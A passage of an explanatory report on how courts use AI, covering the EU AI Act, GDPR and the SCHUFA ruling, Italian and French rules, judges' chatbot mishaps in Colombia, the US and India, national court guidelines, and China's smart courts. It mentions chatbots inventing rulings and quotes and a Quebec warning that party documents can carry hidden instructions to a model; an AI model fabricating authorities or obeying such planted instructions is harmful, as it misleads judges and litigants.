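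These duties mostly concern what a judge is able to do. A court could have trained judges who have full power to reject the tool's drafts but almost never do. Neither article sets a minimum time for review or requires a judge to record why she agreed with a draft. The EDPS (2025), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, warns that simply adding a human does not ensure better outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* similarly argues that both laws neglect the quality of oversight.

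When a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, Article 86 gives the person affected a right to have the deployer explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Had Loomis been sentenced in the EU under these rules, he could have asked what part his score played. The article does not expressly entitle anyone to the formula behind a score, which Loomis did not have.

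### Dates after the 2026 Omnibus

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. For Annex III systems, it postponed the start of Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 6, 14 and 26, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The legislators blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

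Under Article 111(2), the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The recitals to the European Union regulation extend this grace period to every unit of the same type and model. A court could therefore install a drafting tool in 2028 and not face the high-risk duties until August 2030, if the supplier had lawfully put the first copy on the market before December 2027 and had not changed the design.

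The Omnibus did not delay Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems does not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can use the right before then. Courts that use AI must already support their staff's understanding of it, though the Omnibus made clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

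### When a score is already the decision

The GDPR has applied since 2018, and the Omnibus does not affect it. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

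The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice limited this option on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency how it had calculated the applicant's credit score. SCHUFA explained its method in outline but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret, much as Northpointe did with COMPAS.

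SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the agency would not owe people in OQ's position an explanation of an automated decision because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not give them one because it did not know how the score worked. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person has not objected.

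SCHUFA's reasoning could extend to a judge who relies heavily on a tool, but the case concerned private contracts. Under the ruling, the national court must also establish how strongly the human relied on the score. Heavy reliance is easier to show for a lender that refuses almost everyone below a certain score than for a judge who hears one case at a time.

### How far data protection law reaches courts

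The GDPR applies to courts, with several limits. It protects living people, not companies, so a dispute between two companies may involve no one who can invoke Article 22. Member states may restrict the Article 22 right by law to protect judicial independence and judicial proceedings, if they meet the conditions in Article 23. Data protection authorities cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so a litigant will usually have to raise an Article 22 objection with the court itself or on appeal.

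In criminal matters, the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead of the GDPR to the police, prosecutors and criminal courts. Article 11 of the directive requires each member state to prohibit decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. The only exception is for decisions that EU or national law authorises with safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention, so a defendant's consent is not enough. The article also bans profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health.

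The second ban, on discriminatory profiling, does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could apply to a tool like COMPAS. If a judge weighs a score alongside the case file, the first ban probably does not apply, although a court might borrow the reasoning in SCHUFA because the wording is so similar. To apply the second ban, a court would have to choose a measure of discrimination, which would reopen the dispute over false alarms.

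### Italy and France

Italy's Law 132/2025 came into force on 10 October 2025. Under Article 15, whenever AI is used in judicial activity, the magistrate alone decides how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and what measures to adopt, such as orders and judgments. In Italy, "magistrate" covers public prosecutors as well as judges.

The Italian rule goes further than the EU rules in two ways. It has no exception for consent or for decisions that another law authorises, although the Italian parliament could still pass one. It also reserves for a human the steps that lead to the result, so a judge who chose the outcome herself but let a program decide which witness to believe would breach Article 15.

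Article 15 leaves administrative uses to the Ministry of Justice. The ordinary courts also need the ministry's authorisation to test or use AI until the AI Act is fully implemented, so the Omnibus has probably prolonged this power. The article sets no penalty for using AI to make a decision it reserves for a human, and it does not specify whether the resulting order is void.

France has an older, narrower rule. Since 1978, its data protection law has barred courts from basing certain decisions on automated profiles of people. Under the current version, Article 47, no court decision that involves assessing a person's behaviour may be based on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. Article 95 repeats the rule for criminal justice data.

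The French rule omits the word "solely", which the same law uses in its general rule on automated decisions. So on its face, the rule bars a judge from basing a sentence even partly on a score that rates the defendant's personality, whereas the Wisconsin court allowed judges to weigh such a score with other factors. But the rule does not prevent a program from drafting a judgment or interpreting a contract, because neither task requires it to evaluate anyone's personality.

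### A two-minute signature under the four sets of rules

Suppose the shopkeeper brings her claim against the delivery company in a European small claims court. A tool reads the papers, ranks the day's claims by likely outcome and places hers near the bottom. It also drafts an order rejecting her claim, with reasons. The judge opens the file and signs the order two minutes later.

Under the AI Act, the tool is high-risk. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of examples for courts, gives no exemption to a tool that drafts small-claims decisions. Once the duties apply, the supplier must build the tool so that people can oversee it, and the court must assign a competent judge to do so, with enough support. Two minutes is not in itself a breach, but it might be evidence of one if the court gave its judges so many cases that none of them could check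 a draft. The shopkeeper could ask for an explanation under Article 86 if she believed the order had harmed her fundamental rights, but the article would not overturn the order.

She can rely on the GDPR only if she is suing in her own name, because her company would have no such right. The next question is whether the judge meaningfully reviewed the draft. European data protection authorities have advised that human involvement must be more than token and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The judge had both, but may not have used them. Two minutes could be enough for an undisputed invoice, but hardly enough to watch a video and compare two accounts of an accident. If the judge simply adopted the draft, the shopkeeper could argue that the decision was solely automated, or that the judge drew strongly on the ranking in the sense of SCHUFA. The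 court would then need a law that authorised automated decisions with safeguards.

France's special rule would probably not help her. The order may involve an assessment of the driver's behaviour, but a tool that predicts the outcome from the papers does not evaluate his personality. The rule might apply if the tool also rated how honest each party was likely to be. She could still rely on the general French rule against solely automated decisions, but whether it applied would again depend on how much the judge did.

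In Italy, the order would be lawful if the judge had read the draft, checked it against the file and agreed with it. If he had signed it unread, the tool would have assessed the evidence and applied the law, which Article 15 reserves for the judge. She would struggle to prove this. Italy's constitution requires judges to give reasons for their decisions, but the draft already contains reasons, so the order would look complete either way. The AI Act may eventually help her, because it requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and deployers to keep those logs for at least six months. If the log showed when the tool produced the draft, an appeal court could compare that with the time of the signature to see how long the judge could have spent on it.

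## Judges who used chatbots, and the rules courts then made

The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to systems intended for judicial work. General chatbots have no such stated purpose, and a judge, clerk or intern can use one without asking permission. Courts have mostly learned of this use through mistakes, and several have since written rules about it.

### ChatGPT's answers in a Colombian judgment

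In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, a circuit judge in Colombia copied four of its answers into a judgment about a young boy with autism. The boy's mother had asked his health insurer to waive the fees for his therapy and to pay for transport. When it did not waive the fees, she brought a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting fundamental rights. A municipal court ruled for the boy, and the insurer appealed.

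Before using ChatGPT, the circuit judge set out the applicable constitutional provisions, described an earlier ruling about another autistic boy whose insurer had charged similar fees, and concluded that the fees were a barrier to care. He then said he would use AI to extend his arguments. He asked ChatGPT whether an autistic minor is exempt from the fees, whether courts should grant a *tutela* in such cases, whether charging the fee is a barrier to health care, and whether the Constitutional Court had decided similar cases favourably. He wrote in the judgment that he wanted to save drafting time and had checked the answers.

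Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*. On its own initiative, it asked whether the family had received a decision from the competent judge, as due process requires, or from a program. The judge testified under oath that the decision was his and compared the tool to a library's card index.

The court let the ruling stand because the judge had assessed the facts, applied the law and reached his conclusion before he consulted ChatGPT. It still found that he had misused the tool. One answer attributed the fee exemption to the wrong statute, a 2015 law on the national development plan, and the judge reproduced it even though he said he had checked. His disclosure was also incomplete. The court found that ChatGPT's answers changed depending on whether the user claimed to be a judge or a student, so the parties needed more than a list of questions and answers.

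The judge's questions were also a problem, because they came close to asking how to decide the case. The Corte Constitucional barred judges from putting such questions to any tool that is not both specialised in Colombian law and authorised for its courts. A judge may still ask such a tool descriptive questions, such as what autism spectrum disorder is or where to find the relevant rulings, but must treat the answers as risky and verify them.

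The order of paragraphs in a judgment is weak evidence of how the judge reached the decision. A judge who asked ChatGPT first and liked its answer could have written the same text. The court also had the judge's testimony, but he was describing his own conduct in a ruling under review. The case was probably easy because a very similar precedent already supported the same result.

For later cases, judges must tell the parties that they used AI, why they needed it, how the system works and what part its output played in the decision. They must verify the information and keep sensitive data out of external tools. They should also avoid "black box" algorithms, which the court defined as those where people know the inputs and results but not the processing. Read literally, this would exclude ChatGPT, yet the same ruling lets judges use it with care. The court also worried that finding information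 with AI and then verifying it might give judges more work than before.

It ordered the council that administers the judiciary, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, to publish a guide within four months and to send the ruling to every court. The council's *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024) sent out the ruling on 23 September 2024.

### Invented rulings in court orders

The Colombian judge announced that he had used a chatbot. In the United States, two federal judges had to explain their staff's use of AI after litigants found errors in the judges' orders. The ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* lists nonexistent allegations, misstated case outcomes and made-up quotes among the mistakes.

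Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in an order issued on 20 July 2025. He withdrew the order three days later, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. Another judge, Julien Neals, withdrew a ruling in a New Jersey case involving the company CorMedix. Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges to ask for an explanation.

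The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes their replies. Neals said a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and against his chambers' policy. Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public information in the case file. His chambers normally put drafts through several reviews, including a citation check, but an early draft had gone onto the public docket by mistake.

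Neals had banned AI drafting in his chambers, but the intern used AI anyway. Neither judge's order had gone through a proper review, which might have caught the errors, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025). Both judges then changed their procedures, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft, with a printed copy of each cited case attached to the final version. Neals put his ban in writing and added several levels of review. The added review is the more useful of Neals's changes, since the intern had already ignored a ban.

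Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeal judge, told the ABA Journal that a judge's error is worse than a lawyer's because "it becomes the law". That overstates the effect of a trial court's rulings, which do not usually bind other judges. But unlike a lawyer's brief, a trial judge's order has immediate legal force. Wingate's order had stopped a state from enforcing a statute.

In March 2026, the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec judgment cited rulings that did not exist. This raised the possibility that the judge had used generative AI, though nobody has established that. The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reports that the episode still made Quebec's judges feel they urgently needed rules.

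India's former chief justice, D. Y. Chandrachud, described two more cases in a speech on 28 November 2026, reported in Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges*. In one, a trial judge in Andhra Pradesh had relied on four invented Supreme Court rulings. According to Chandrachud, the Supreme Court later held that basing a decision on nonexistent judgments was misconduct as well as an error. In the other case, a tribunal cited real Supreme Court judgments but attributed invented passages to them.

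The tribunal's kind of error, an invented paragraph in a real judgment, is harder to find. Chandrachud estimated that a person can catch a nonexistent citation in 30 seconds, but an invented paragraph will pass a casual check. Someone has to open the judgment and look for the words. Wingate's rule about printed cases helps because the reviewer already has the text.

These incidents cannot show how often judges use chatbots. All but the Colombian case were discovered because of false statements that an outsider could check. If a judge copies a chatbot's reasoning and every citation is real, the parties have nothing to notice. As models invent fewer cases, fewer of these errors will appear, however much judges delegate to chatbots.

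### Asking a model in the open

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), Kevin Newsom, a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, suggested that judges might consult language models about the ordinary meaning of words. A landscaper had installed a ground-level trampoline in a customer's garden, a child was hurt on it, and the landscaper's insurer refused to defend him against the resulting claim. One issue was whether the work counted as "landscaping" under his policy. The court decided for the insurer on another ground. Newsom agreed with the decision but wrote separately. He had asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" ordinarily means and whether installing such a trampoline qualifies, and he included the exchange in his opinion.

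He was asking how people use a word, which is a more promising question for a language model than one about case law, because the model's training text may show that usage. Readers could also see his questions and ask them again, although the Colombian court found that the answers can change with the context a user gives.

A dictionary could have answered the first question. The second was riskier because it asked the model to apply a disputed term to the facts, which is what the parties wanted the court to do. Under the Colombian distinction between descriptive questions and questions about the outcome, a judge could probably ask only the first. The model's answer could do no harm in *Snell* because the court did not need it.

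Judges who are open about using AI can be criticized even when nobody has found an error. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeal court, reviewed a Texas voting case, *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*. It noted that the trial judge had told the Wall Street Journal about using AI as an adjunct to his work on a case about Texas election law. The court said it was uncertain whether the interview concerned this case. It warned that AI must not replace legal judgment, and that the public must not come to believe that federal judges outsource their judgment. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reproduces the passage.

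The trial judge had also written about the subject in *Judging AI* (2025), a *Judicature* article that draws on his experience of a trial without a jury in a case of that name, with thousands of pages of evidence. The Fifth Circuit's second warning concerns what the public believes, and a judge can heed it by not discussing the use of AI. If other judges respond that way, litigants will learn less about how AI is used in their cases.

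### What a party can do about a delegated decision

T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer, was representing himself in family proceedings in Nevada before a state judge, Mari Parlade. He tried to sue, and Yona's *No Can Sue* sets out his allegations. Parlade had denied five of his motions together as frivolous because they lacked a required heading, "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES". Phillips said they did contain the heading, but not in capital letters. He inferred that an AI tool had missed it and that Parlade had not checked the result.

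That is weak evidence, because an ordinary search for the capitalised phrase would also have missed the heading, and a hurried clerk or a judge who insisted on the exact form might have missed it too. The lawsuit was also one of a series. In the US District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), Magistrate Judge Nancy Koppe counted at least ten unsuccessful federal cases that Phillips had brought over alleged misconduct connected with state courts.

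In the United States, judges have absolute immunity from damages claims over their judicial acts, even if they acted maliciously or exceeded their authority. They lose this immunity only if the act was not judicial or the judge clearly had no jurisdiction at all. Phillips argued that both exceptions applied, because a judge who relies "wholly" on AI, with no human thought, performs no judicial act and has no power to rule in that way.

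The federal court dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade* on 12 August 2026, without leave to file the claim again. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made*, by AI, quotes the reasoning of the judge, Gloria Navarro. To decide whether an act is judicial, a court considers whether:

- it is a normal judicial function;
- the events took place in the judge's chambers;
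- the dispute centred on a case pending before the judge;
- the events arose from a confrontation with the judge in her official capacity.

Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, and this one was in Phillips's pending case. He did not allege that anything happened outside chambers, and he cited no authority for the claim that using AI removed Parlade's jurisdiction.

Navarro applied the test to the facts as Phillips alleged them, so immunity held even if Parlade had delegated everything. The test depends on the kind of act the judge performed, not on how she reached her decision. Navarro did not find that Parlade had used AI or that a judge may lawfully delegate a decision to it. Berman adds that no fact in the decision supports the allegation.

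Eugene Volokh, the law professor who drew attention to the case, says a litigant can still appeal in the state courts, seek other legal remedies or file a disciplinary complaint against the judge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*.

An appeal works well when a judge's delegation to a machine has left an error in the ruling. The ABA Journal reports, for instance, that a Georgia appeal court overturned a divorce decree because the trial judge's order relied on fake case law. The Volokh Conspiracy recommends that litigants check any adverse decision for invented material, since that costs less than filing an appeal. But an appeal court normally examines whether a ruling is right on the evidence and the law, so it may find no error if a judge signs a machine's draft unread and the draft is sound.

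Proof that a judge delegated a decision to a chatbot would have to come from inside her chambers, as chatbot records, drafts or testimony. Immunity ended Phillips's case before he could demand any of that evidence. The Colombian court itself called the judge to testify, and the explanations from Wingate and Neals came out only after a senator wrote to them, but an ordinary litigant can't count on either kind of intervention.

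### The rules compared

Judges in England and Wales have had guidance on AI since December 2023. Its latest version, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), accepts generative AI as a possible "secondary tool" and makes judges personally responsible for everything produced in their name. It recommends against using chatbots for legal analysis, or for research that the judge cannot verify independently. It also warns that public chatbots often rely on American law.

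In October 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* added a policy for adopting AI tools across the courts. Under its safeguards, summarised in Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*, judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access disabled. A steering group led by Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, must assess each new product or use before it goes ahead.

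Quebec's four levels of court adopted joint guidelines in September 2026, when none of them had an approved, secure AI tool. In India, a Supreme Court committee published draft regulations on 3 June 2026, meant to cover every court from the Supreme Court down to trial courts and tribunals. In a speech in late November, Chandrachud suggested changes to them "before the regulations are finalised", in Business Standard's words. Two days later, Morocco's Supreme Council of the Judiciary issued circular 26/49, which iAfrica describes as rules for commercial AI tools until an official judicial one is ready.

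US federal courts have temporary guidance dated 31 July 2025, eleven days after Wingate's order. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) described it to Grassley as general suggestions that leave room for experiment.

In the table, "none reported" means that the press accounts of the text mention no such rule.

| | Permitted uses | Banned uses | Disclosure | Checking | Binding force |
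|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Summaries and administrative tasks; pilots include transcription, redaction and chronologies | Determining the outcome; displacing the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion | No general duty to describe preparatory work | Judge reads the underlying documents, and verifies and approves every output | Guidance and policy from the judiciary |
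| Quebec | Correcting, rephrasing or translating the judge's own text; descriptive summaries; finding information in specified sources | Legal reasoning; analysing facts; weighing evidence or credibility; deciding the outcome; drafting any of these parts | None reported | Independent verification of AI material | Joint guidelines signed by the heads of the courts |
| India (draft) | Case management, transcription, translation, research | Rating risk for bail; judging a witness's credibility; opaque systems where rights or liberty are at stake | Parties disclose AI use in submissions; public bodies keep a register of courts' tools | None reported, but a database would record incidents | None until adopted |
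| Morocco | Searching laws and precedents, summarising, translating | Replacing the judge in forming a conviction or deciding | None reported | Every law, reference and precedent checked against official sources | Circular from the judicial council |
| US federal courts | Use and experiment, with courts encouraged to define tasks | No outright ban; caution against delegating core functions | Users consider whether and to whom to disclose | Recommended for all output | Temporary suggestions |

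UNESCO, the United Nations' education, science and culture agency, published guidelines for courts and tribunals in December 2025. They are recommendations, so they bind a judge only if her judiciary or legislature adopts them.

All the national texts leave the decision to the judge, but they differ on using AI for research. Morocco's council and the Indian committee treat it as routine help, while the English guidance advises judges to use chatbots only to recall material they would recognise as correct. AI research can affect the outcome of a case without anyone noticing. If a tool finds five rulings for the shopkeeper and misses the one for the delivery company, a judge who checks all five will find no mistake. She will learn of the missing ruling only if she searches for herself or the company's lawyer cites it.

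In Morocco, the council says judges should not rely on AI as an "absolute basis" for a decision at this stage. Like "solely" in Virginia's earlier bill, that phrase could be read to allow partial reliance. The council's broader rule that AI must never replace judges in deciding cases counts against that reading.

The texts differ more on disclosure. Colombian judges must tell the parties that they have used AI. English judges need not, because they are not generally obliged to describe how they prepared a judgment. The English position has some merit, since judges do not list the textbooks they consulted or the points a judicial assistant raised. But a party who is never told that her evidence was machine-translated can't object to errors in the translation. Chandrachud wants litigants to know when a tool has translated their evidence or summarised their appeal. His proposal would cover uses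 that the English guidance counts as ordinary preparation.

### Is anything left for a Quebec judge to use?

Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who studies how to make law and policy easier to use, agrees with Quebec's courts that only humans should judge, but he objects to how they wrote their AI guidelines. In *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (Canadian Lawyer, 2026), he calls the guidelines a list of prohibitions and risks. He says this leaves judges either to avoid AI whenever they are unsure what is allowed or to conclude that no use of it would comply.

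The guidelines let a judge ask a tool to correct or rephrase text she has written, but their restrictions on data rule out much of this use. She should not give the tool a draft judgment, her notes on a pending case or information that the law protects. She also may not give it documents from the parties unless someone has appropriately verified their content, because a document can contain hidden instructions to the model. According to Shniger, the guidelines do not define that verification, and they acknowledge that most of the material behind judges' decisions is confidential. A judge could perhaps use a tool to polish a lecture or a judgment that is already public.

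These restrictions exist largely because the courts lack a secure tool. A tool that kept data inside the court would remove much of the confidentiality problem, though not the risk from hidden instructions. Quebec's courts could then relax the rules on data without changing their position on who decides cases.

Shniger's objection to the rule on summaries would remain. Under that rule, a tool may restate who said what and in what order, but may not judge what is relevant or credible. He argues that this wastes AI's strength, which is pointing out inconsistencies. Suppose the neighbour puts the accident at 8:10 in his statement and at 8:40 in court. A tool that lists the two times side by side has only restated them. If it calls them a contradiction, it has begun to assess his evidence, because he may have been talking about two different moments. Even a plain summary has to leave things out,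 based on what seems relevant. So the rule is hard to apply strictly, but it addresses a real danger, since a judge who sees a witness labelled "inconsistent" before reading his statement may read it differently.

### Polishing a text or drafting the reasons

Most of these rules assume that a judge can use AI to improve her wording without it affecting her reasoning. Quebec's guidelines explicitly distinguish between the two, and the European Commission's draft exemption for polishing tools relies on a similar distinction.

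Even small edits can change a judge's finding. If the judge in the van case writes, "The video is probably genuine, and it supports the neighbour's account," a tool asked for crisper prose might return, "The genuine video confirms the neighbour's account." The new version drops "probably" and changes "supports" to "confirms", so an appeal court would read it as a stronger finding than the judge made. Translation carries the same risk, particularly with words such as "may" and "must".

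In 2023, Birss had ChatGPT write part of a judgment. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) calls him the first judge known to have done so. He defended this by saying that he was about to do the task himself, knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. He also took full personal responsibility for the text.

The English rules would probably still allow that with an approved tool, because the judge verified the output and the tool did not replace his reasoning. In Quebec, it would depend on what the passage did, because a judge there may not have AI formulate the reasons for a decision, however well she knows the answer. The Colombian court upheld the circuit judge's ruling because he had decided before he turned to ChatGPT.

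The English approach depends on the judge's own account of what she knew, which nobody else can test. The approach based on timing is no easier to verify, and it gives too little weight to how writing out the reasons can change a judge's mind. A judge sometimes finds that she cannot justify her provisional conclusion because a step is missing or a precedent supports the opposite result. If she instead asks a language model for reasons, it will produce fluent ones for either side, and she won't discover the problem. The Colombian judge asked ChatGPT for this kind of help, to extend the arguments for a decision he had already made.

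Quebec's line is stricter than it needs to be for a judge who really does know the answer, but it makes the tool's work easier to check. After a tool polishes her text, a judge can use ordinary software to mark every word that changed, and would see at once that "probably" had disappeared. She has no earlier version to compare if the tool drafts the reasons from scratch, so she has to check each sentence against the case file and her own view of the case.

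## AI inside China's courts

Judges in Shenzhen have a language model that the courts helped build for them. Its main use is drafting the reasons for their decisions, which Quebec's guidelines forbid judges to delegate to AI. Chinese courts also use software that finds similar cases, checks evidence or warns when a draft judgment departs from earlier ones. But the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, forbids AI to decide any case.

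### The 2022 opinion

China's Supreme People's Court prohibits AI from deciding a case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. The rule is in point 5 of the court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, a policy document that took effect nationwide on 8 December 2022. AI output may serve only as a reference, and whoever decides the case bears the responsibility. Users may decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

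Most of the opinion promotes AI, and the court wants AI to support every stage of a case by 2030. Point 8 lists tools for handling cases, such as evidence review, similar-case searches and drafting. Point 10 lists tools for managing courts, including warnings about deviating judgments and checks for irregular conduct and corruption.

Point 5 of the opinion lets AI output inform the supervision of judges as well as their decisions, so the "user" of a warning could be a judge's superior. The judge's right to decline AI assistance may therefore not protect her from these warnings, and the opinion does not settle whether she can opt out. It requires AI tools to be open to examination by the responsible authorities but gives litigants no express right to examine them.

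### Similar cases

In *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, Luo (2026) uses fieldwork and court documents to describe systems that require judges to search for similar cases before ruling. An algorithm selects the cases a judge sees, and the system flags rulings that depart from them. Luo found that internal court authorities, rather than the law, often define what counts as similar.

*司法正义的区差规律* (Jiang and Sun, 2024), a study of regional differences in sentencing, reports that a 2020 guideline limits the search to rulings by the Supreme People's Court and by courts in the judge's own province. The search can therefore make rulings within a province more alike without bringing them closer to rulings elsewhere.

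Litigants may never learn which retrieved cases the judge saw. Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Yicai in *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026) that Chinese judgments cannot cite earlier rulings in their reasons, because China's system is based on statutes. If a retrieved case persuades the judge, the losing party may be unable to find it and argue that their own case is different.

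### Warnings about unusual sentences

*人工智能辅助法官决策研究*, a study of AI assistance for judges, used a neural network and 460,486 records from China's public judgments website to predict sentences, then looked for cases where the actual sentence was out of line with the prediction. If a judge drafted a sentence of eight months for a theft and such a network predicted fourteen, a warning system could flag the draft, provided the gap was unusually large.

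The prediction reflects judges' past decisions, which may not match what the law requires. For one offence, misappropriating an organisation's funds, the study found that using the money for business had an abnormal statistical effect on sentences. The researchers also had legal experts check whether the software was right to flag two cases. A flag is a good reason to reread a case, but it does not prove that the judge made a mistake.

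Chinese courts have for years used software that warns of inconsistent judgments. Southeast University's *The Achievements of Big Data Base in Law School* (2018) reported that many courts in Jiangsu province already used a system, which its law school had helped develop, to detect different judgments in similar cases. The systems Luo describes show an alert when a draft differs from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, and some propose a correction. A judge who wants to keep her draft must justify it to the court's leaders before proceeding.

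### Evidence and case files

AI can influence a criminal case before it reaches a judge. In the European Chinese Law Research Hub's *Smart Courts, Smart Governance Series*, Wanqiang Wu and Xifen Lin describe a Shanghai prosecutor reviewing a theft with an AI system that analyses the evidence, recommends similar cases and suggests within minutes whether to detain the suspect. Liu Zifan's *司法人工智能* (2022) examines Shanghai's "206" system for criminal cases and warns that such tools strengthen the authorities and could upset the balance between prosecution, defence and court. Liu proposes disclosing the algorithms and using AI to help the parties too.

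Shanghai's courts have a separate "digital court" project. The Shanghai High People's Court's *上海“数字法院”（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求*, a procurement document for the project's second phase, explains that the project began in 2023 by warning supervisors and judges' reviewers about flaws in cases. The second phase is meant to help judges directly. One planned function extracts the points a judge needs to examine in a given type of case and displays them on screen. A judge who disagrees with the list can edit it and save her version.

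That is an easier way to disagree than explaining a draft to the court's leaders. But the judge has to notice the problem first, and if a list leaves out a point, she has no reason to look for it.

### Drafting reasons in Shenzhen

The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court began developing its system with an AI company in 2023 and assigned eleven judges to the project full time. The system went live on 28 June 2024. According to Yicai, its developers adapted a leading Chinese language model using laws, judgments and legal scholarship. The system first handled civil and commercial cases and now also covers criminal and administrative ones.

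The system summarises the facts and disputed issues from the parties' papers and evidence, suggests questions for the hearing, and drafts reasons once the judge has reached a preliminary decision. In 2026, the courts added an agent that plans its own steps to answer a judge's questions from the case file.

*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a pattern in which the judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasons for it, and the judge revises those reasons. Liu, who spoke to about twenty judges and developers, expects the pattern to last because responsibility must stay with a human.

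The model drafts reasons for whichever result the judge gives it, which is close to how the Colombian judge used ChatGPT. A Shenzhen judge can rewrite any sentence she dislikes, but she is unlikely to learn from the draft that her decision was wrong.

Liu warns of an "echo of bias", in which a model's well-structured argument for a judge's first view may entrench her errors. He told the HKU Bulletin (2025) that the convenience of a model might reduce self-reflection. *How do judges use large language models?* reports mixed results from an experiment with real judges, and Liu told Yicai that the echo of bias was still more a concern than a finding.

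The judge's first step is also less independent than the pattern suggests, because she may read the system's summary and ask its suggested questions before making her preliminary decision. In the van case, a summary might omit the flickering number plate in the shopkeeper's video. The judge could then decide without considering the flicker, and the draft reasons would support a decision the software had already influenced. Li Bin, a lawyer quoted in Caixin Global's *China’s Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026), advises judges to review the case details themselves instead of relying on AI summaries.

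Opinions differ on how well these models handle statutes. Liu says Shenzhen's system almost never invents legal provisions because it retrieves them from authoritative databases while drafting. *AI for China's Courts* (Sprick, 2026) reports much weaker results on LawBench, a test of Chinese legal language models. The models predicted criminal sentences well but did substantially worse when they had to cite specific articles or apply them accurately. Retrieval may explain the difference, but Liu's account rests partly on what judges told him and is not a published error rate.

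Luo reports that experimental systems in some courts can draft an entire judgment from templates, including the verdict. Judges at one court in Jiangsu choose mostly among outcomes that the software has prepared. They called the result "multiple-choice justice" because they had little room to add their own views.

### Use, speed and outcomes

The figures on use come mainly from the courts. According to a 2023 report on court technology cited by Sprick, over 97 per cent of Chinese courts used automatic case recommendations, 98 per cent used generative AI and 91 per cent used sentencing tools. Liu and Li call Shenzhen's model, which came into use only in 2024, arguably the first in the world that a court has used systematically to write judgments, so the generative AI figure probably includes simpler software that fills in document templates. None of the figures shows how many judges use the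 tools or how often they follow them.

Shenzhen's courts have used their AI system in more than 600,000 cases. China Daily (2025) reported that the system had cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes. Zheng (2026) reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that, by the court's own figures, each judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, up from 495 in 2024. The 2025 figure was 261 more than the average in Guangdong, Shenzhen's province.

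That 50 per cent rise does not show how much the AI contributed. The number of cases a judge handles also depends on how many people sue, what they sue about and how the court divides the work. Judges who handle small loans told Liu that the system was of little use to them because those cases need little reasoning. If Shenzhen received more of them in 2025, the average would have risen without much help from the model. The system had also been running for half of 2024, so that year is a poor baseline.

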